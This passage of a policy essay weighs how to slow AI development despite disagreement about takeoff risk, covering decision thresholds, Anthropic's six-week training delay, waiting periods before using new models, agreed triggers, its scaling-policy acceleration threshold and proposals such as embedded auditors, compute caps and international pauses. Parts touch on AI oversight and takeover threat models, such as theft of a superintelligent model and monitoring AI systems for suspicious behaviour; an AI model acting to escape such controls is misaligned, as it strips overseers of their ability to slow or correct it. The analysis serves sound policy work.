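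A government that leaves AI companies alone because the estimates are unreliable is still making a decision, and it is acting as though p were below its threshold. An imprecise estimate can be good enough. If the threshold is 2%, someone who is sure that p lies between 5% and 60% can act without a more exact figure. But the published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, so the median expert in the 2022 tournament would act and the median superforecaster would wait. If D were 1,000C, the threshold would be 0.2% and both would act. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against this step, because a large enough D can justify almost any policy, however weak the evidence is.

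Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes separating what people know from what they don't, which a single probability doesn't show. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the evidence supports a star on one side in six, which Lohn calls the belief in a star. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the plausibility is four in six. Similarly, a person who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe might have strong evidence, with belief and plausibility both at 25%, or almost none, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%.

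Lohn's method represents ignorance more faithfully, but it doesn't determine what to do. In the second case, belief is far below a 2% threshold and plausibility is far above it. A cautious person might act on the plausibility, while someone who wants proof before accepting restrictions would use the belief. They still need a rule for deciding under ignorance, and they could disagree about that rule as much as they did about their estimates.

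Physicists have worked with far lower thresholds than these. Arthur Compton reportedly wanted the Manhattan Project to continue only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million (Ronak_Mehta, 2025, *Ronak_Mehta's Shortform*). Hans Bethe later denied that there had been any such threshold, saying ignition was impossible. When people feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, one estimate put the chance below two in 100 million. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that this still amounted to an expected 120 deaths. In both cases, physicists could use theory to argue that the risk was tiny. AI companies have no such theory, so they couldn't show that they met a standard like Compton's even if their systems were safe.

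Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want restrictions. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, places it on the companies, and wants superintelligence banned until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. While people disagree, development continues under Narayanan and Kapoor's rule and stops under Tegmark's. But Narayanan and Kapoor apply their rule only to governments and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so a company head who fears a takeoff can't cite their argument as a reason not to slow down.

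They recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that governments should also make sure their policies help if the risk is high. An immediate slowdown would sacrifice a lot if the danger isn't real, and leaving AI companies alone could be disastrous if it is. Preparing to slow down would sacrifice little if there is no danger and could make a timely slowdown possible if there is.

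## Can the decision to slow down be prepared before people agree?

Preparing to slow down helps most when the action lag is long, and its length depends on who acts. A company can postpone its own training run within days. Laws and treaties take much longer, but a lot of that time goes into work that can start before anyone decides to slow down.

| Measure | Work before the decision | From decision to effect |
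|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 9 months, from bill to signature | 3 months |
| EU AI Act | 32 months, from proposal to political agreement | 32 months, until the EU could fine developers of general-purpose models |
| Montreal Protocol | 30 months, from the Vienna Convention to signature | 15 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 57 months of talks, on and off | 2 months |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, until August 2026, 32 months after the agreement. If the EU had reached that agreement on the first day of the 19-month takeoff calculated earlier and then moved at the same speed, enforcement would have begun 13 months after the takeoff ended. The Act also deals mainly with models that companies put on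 the market, while much of a takeoff could happen inside a company before it releases anything.

SB 53 was quicker but does much less. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it gives California no power to slow their research.

Governments can move faster if they already have the legal power to act. The UK was able to lock down ten days after the true spread of COVID-19 became clear, partly because a 1984 public health act already let ministers impose restrictions by regulation. A legislature could likewise pass a law now that gives the government the power to halt a training run, and leave the decision to use that power for later.

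Preparation can make a treaty quicker to agree, as the 1963 nuclear test ban shows. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union had been negotiating since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. In July 1963 they set aside underground tests, which were hard to detect from abroad, and within two weeks agreed to ban all others. The treaty came into force in October. They could move quickly because they knew each other's positions and could check compliance from outside. No comparable method exists yet for checking that another country has slowed its AI research.

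### Why a six-week delay might gain only two or three days

The quickest slowdown is one that a company imposes on itself. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei described it as a way to meet a higher standard of safety. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January.

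*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". Amodei says the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6–12 months. But according to the AI Futures Project's model, which Lifland (2026) cites in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 8 to 12 hours per week of delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

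Both can be right, because Amodei compares the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while Lifland asks how much later dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November, so the model will arrive later but should also be better. The company mainly loses the new model's help with research during those six weeks. If the new model would make research 6% faster than existing models do, getting it 42 days later sets research back by about 42 × 0.06, or 2.5 days. This is a simplified calculation, not the project's own, but it shows how a long delay can have a small effect.

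A company that stopped all its AI research for six weeks would delay its own progress by about six weeks. Worldwide progress would be delayed by less if a rival was close behind.

The figure of two or three days also leaves out how Anthropic wants to use the time. It wants to improve alignment and better protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In Christiano's scenario, the theft of a superintelligent model ends the chance to slow down, so preventing it could preserve that chance for much longer than three days. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

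### Waiting before using a new model

Amodei's essay announcing the delay also proposes a rule that should slow a takeoff more. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout a takeoff would postpone AI that can fully automate AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With waits of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months for the first and about three and a half to five months for the second.

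These waits have a larger effect than the training delay because they slow the feedback loop every time it goes round. The takeoff curve used earlier gives a rough idea of how the effect adds up. After p years' worth of progress, the pace of research on that curve is e^(p/T), where T is the length of the takeoff. If the AI systems doing the research are always w years older than the newest ones, they are behind by about w × e^(p/T) years' worth of progress. This lowers the pace by a fraction of about w × e^(p/T) / T, so each further year's worth of progress takes about w/T years longer than it would have. Adding this up gives

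total delay ≈ w × p/T = w × ln(pace),

where the pace is what it would have been without the wait. A 14-day wait therefore delays progress by about 14 days at the point where research would otherwise be running at 2.7 times its starting pace, and by about 28 days at 7.4 times. The formula is only accurate when the wait is much shorter than the takeoff. The AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed but gives delays of a similar size.

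A waiting period lengthens the window W without changing A or L. It also works before anyone agrees that a takeoff has begun, because it applies to every new model. But Lifland's estimates for the longer waits rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company and its regulator could easily disagree about which models those are.

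### Agreeing on what to do if it happens

People who don't yet agree about a takeoff can also agree on a trigger, an observation that will set off a stated action. Two people who disagree about whether a river will flood can still agree to close the road if the water passes a mark on the bridge. They can argue about where to put the mark while the road is dry.

Suppose a trigger would go off in 90% of real takeoffs, and there is a 5% chance that it goes off if there is no takeoff. It sets off a slowdown that costs C. The believer, who gives a takeoff a probability of 50%, expects to pay

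0.5 × 0.9C + 0.5 × 0.05C ≈ 0.48C.

The sceptic, at 1%, expects to pay

0.01 × 0.9C + 0.99 × 0.05C ≈ 0.06C.

Someone who believes a takeoff is coming accepts an agreed trigger for slowing down because it will probably slow a real takeoff. Without the agreement, the sceptic would oppose a slowdown until it was too late. The sceptic accepts because the agreement will probably never require a slowdown, and because it may end demands for one now. A sceptic who rejects even a very reliable trigger probably has another reason for opposing a slowdown, such as a dislike of regulation, and it is useful to learn that early.

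About 85% of the sceptic's expected loss comes from false alarms. If the chance of one were 1% instead of 5%, that expected loss would be less than 0.02C. The two will still bargain about the trigger, because the sceptic wants one that rarely goes off by mistake, while the believer wants one that rarely fails to go off when it should.

The agreement is hardest to keep when the trigger goes off. The trigger is 18 times as likely to go off in a takeoff as without one, so the sceptic's probability of a takeoff rises from 1% to only 15%. The sceptic will think it was probably a false alarm and be tempted to back out. In the earlier act-or-wait model, 15% can still be far more than enough to justify slowing down. But people tend to look for excuses when keeping a promise would hurt them, so the slowdown should be automatic or controlled by someone who wouldn't lose by it.

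A trigger strong enough to convince the sceptic outright would need a likelihood ratio of 891, the same 6.8 nats as before, so it would save no time. The weaker trigger needs only 2.9 nats. With the monthly readings from the one-year takeoff, evidence of that strength builds up after 7.4 months on average, while the sceptic reaches 90% after 8.4. If slowing down takes four months, waiting for the sceptic would start it about ten days too late, while acting on the weaker trigger would leave more than two weeks to spare. The weaker trigger also avoids any delay from bargaining after people agree.

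All of this requires an observation that both sides will recognise when it comes. Amodei's essay makes a conditional promise without one. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping would therefore depend on a change in what Anthropic's leaders believe, which nobody else can check.

### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more capable models, contains a trigger for self-acceleration. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic can meet it in either of two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is what Anthropic calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". It has several conditions:

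- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline pace.
- The pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- AI doing research or engineering is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
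- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

The current version of the policy took effect in July 2026. Since then, several people and documents have differed on whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

| Date (2026) | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI research has sped up, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| August | Private version of the report | The best estimate is just below 2, and a figure above 2 is plausible |
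| 2 November | Anthropic's share prospectus | Anthropic may meet the threshold imminently |
| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold with the models of 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
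| 10 November | Amended prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

These statements conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different things. The system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, covers a single model, while the prospectus covers the whole company's pace. METR looked back at July. Zinner treats METR's "early warning threshold" as the automated-research threshold in the policy, and adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by July. Cotra used METR's public findings to judge the company's position in November. None of the statements suggests that a model can replace Anthropic's researchers, and according to the Mythos 5.2 card, that model is not close to doing so.

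Anthropic changed the wording of its prospectus every week or so. In the first version, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In the version of 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, also quotes the new statement that the company might imminently meet the threshold. Eight days later the company had met it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors may have been the first outsiders to be told. Companies are liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, which might explain why Anthropic disclosed so much in this one.

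### How a trigger inherits the dispute

Everyone knew what the threshold was, so the dispute was about how to measure the pace. METR thinks Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. If that range is a 95% interval, there is about a 50% chance that the true multiple is above the threshold of 2. With measurements this uncertain, an evaluator would need an estimate of about 2.6 to be 90% sure that the company had crossed the threshold, and about 1.5 to be 90% sure that it hadn't. When the estimate falls between those figures, careful people can disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. In the one-year takeoff, the pace takes more than three months to rise from 1.5 to 2.6 times normal, and that time adds to the delay that the trigger was supposed to remove.

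Estimates made earlier in the year were even further apart. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A system card that Anthropic published about six weeks before METR's assessment gave a factor of at least 1.5.

The baseline is also open to argument. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires a baseline without significant help from AI. If AI was already making progress 10% faster in METR's baseline period, a measured speed-up of 1.9 becomes 2.1. Using an earlier period of faster progress as the baseline, if Anthropic had one, would lower the figure. Both adjustments are reasonable, and either can change whether the company has reached a threshold of 2.

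Believers and sceptics disagree about whether AI is the cause of a speed-up, so a trigger that depends on the cause can't avoid their disagreement. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the speed-up of 2025, but it also thought its AI models were a key reason the faster pace had continued. The policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. That is easier to meet than a requirement of proof, but people also disagree about what is plausible.

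Benchmark scores show acceleration only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for them will act late. Including expected progress can let it act in time, but forecasts are harder to check. Zinner points out that METR lists Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the material it could not pass on because of redactions. The public therefore learned that Anthropic had met its threshold without seeing most of the evidence, and the prospectus did not specify which future models Anthropic meant or how much it expected them to speed up research.

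Anthropic also writes the threshold, collects the data and decides when it has met the conditions. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. A company can have good reasons to update a threshold as people learn more. But if it can rewrite the threshold as it gets close to reaching it, a sceptic and a believer can't be sure what they have agreed to.

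Even without any of these disputes, this trigger would not have slowed AI development much. According to Zinner, once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, pursue ambitious security research, and test its models' alignment systematically. The policy has more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the amended prospectus, the company was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the first version of the prospectus that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down without the rest of the industry. Anthropic has since delayed a training run unilaterally, though its research continues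 for most purposes.

A trigger for a slowdown would work better if it used something people can count without first explaining it. One candidate is the share of AI research that AI systems do with only high-level supervision. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic put this share at 26% in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier, which means it doubled about once a month. If people could measure it only to within a factor of two, they could dispute whether it had crossed a 10% threshold while it rose from 5% to 20%, which would take about two months at that rate. The faster an indicator moves, the less time there is to argue about whether it has crossed the threshold. But a company could keep the reported share low by having people nominally supervise more of the work, and a high share does not prove that research has become much faster.

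### Which remedies save time, and where

Chan and colleagues recommend putting auditors inside the leading AI companies. This would mainly speed up detection. METR published its findings twelve weeks after starting work at Anthropic, whereas an auditor already there could report a change within weeks. Amodei supports the idea in his essay, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Auditors would do less to speed up agreement unless outsiders trusted them or could see their evidence. According to Brinsa, METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its review, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

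Chan and colleagues also want companies to report how much AI research is automated, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. If every company had to publish these figures in the same form, people would detect changes sooner and have one less thing to disagree about. Anthropic has begun publishing such figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. But these figures don't show what other companies are doing, and Anthropic can stop publishing them because they are voluntary.

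Amodei would also let governments block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A government that already had this power could act much faster once it decided that a model was too dangerous, but that decision is the hardest thing to agree about. Lifland supports giving governments the power but expects contested judgement calls to be unavoidable, given the current state of risk assessment.

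Lifland's preferred way to slow AI research is to cap the computing power that companies use for it. A cap doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of danger, and chips are easier to count than capabilities are to measure. Like a waiting period, it would mostly lengthen the window. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, halving the computing power for experiments would slow software progress by about 30%. If AIs did all the research work and had to run on the same reduced stock of chips, progress would slow by half. People would still fight over setting the cap, but they could do so before a takeoff began.

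Chan and colleagues also suggest a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. This too would lengthen the window, but enforcing it requires a way to measure capability. One possible yardstick is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ)],

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the word or piece of a word that actually came next, and N is the number of predictions. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores.

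People could agree considerably sooner if every company calculated one number in the same way. But companies also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Presumably this can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text. If so, a company could stay within its limit while its models became more dangerous, and people who agreed on the number would still disagree about whether it mattered.

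Irving's proposal for a temporary pause also works as a trigger, because the pause would start when a company is about to train a very dangerous model. The company could stop almost at once, so the action lag would be short. But the condition is hard to apply because a company can't test a model it hasn't trained yet, and Irving expects the disagreement about whether the model will be very dangerous to outlast the others. A threshold for something measurable, such as the computing power used in the training run, would be easier to enforce but would sometimes stop a harmless model or miss a dangerous one.

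A pause could depend on what rivals do as well as on evidence. If each leading company promised to stop only if the others did, none would have to fear losing its lead by signing. Even a company that expected the others to refuse could sign, since its promise would not then require it to stop. Such promises could remove most of the bargaining that would otherwise follow agreement. However, they require a way to check that everyone has stopped, and one company that refuses to sign can release all the others.

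Chan and colleagues make several other recommendations that would shorten the action lag. They want companies to monitor high-stakes AI research experiments and build ways to shut them down. They also want governments to secure agreements that would let countries slow AI down when necessary without fear of falling behind, and to develop the tools for verifying those agreements ahead of time. A RAND paper, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, recommends that the United States spend money now on keeping its options open, because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown. This would include spending on technology to verify possible agreements, expertise in regulating AI, and emergency plans. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares the present US approach to working only on a car's engine and never on its brakes.

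Believers and sceptics can make all of these preparations without agreeing about a takeoff, but someone has to pay for tools that may never be used. Sceptics may also worry that governments will use the tools simply because they exist. That worry is easier to address if the law that creates a power also sets the condition for using it and an expiry date.

The AI Futures Project doubts that preparation and a domestic slowdown would be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. The project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate during the pause. The pause is the quickest action to take effect, and it would make time for an agreement, which is the slowest. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, development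 would resume, as slowly as possible without losing the US lead. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

If the US lead is 6–12 months, the United States could pause for roughly that long before losing it. The final talks, signing and ratification of the test ban took less than three months in total, but they followed nearly five years of negotiation. The ozone treaty came into force almost four years after the first convention. At those speeds, governments could conclude an agreement during the pause if they had already prepared it, but they could not negotiate one from the beginning.
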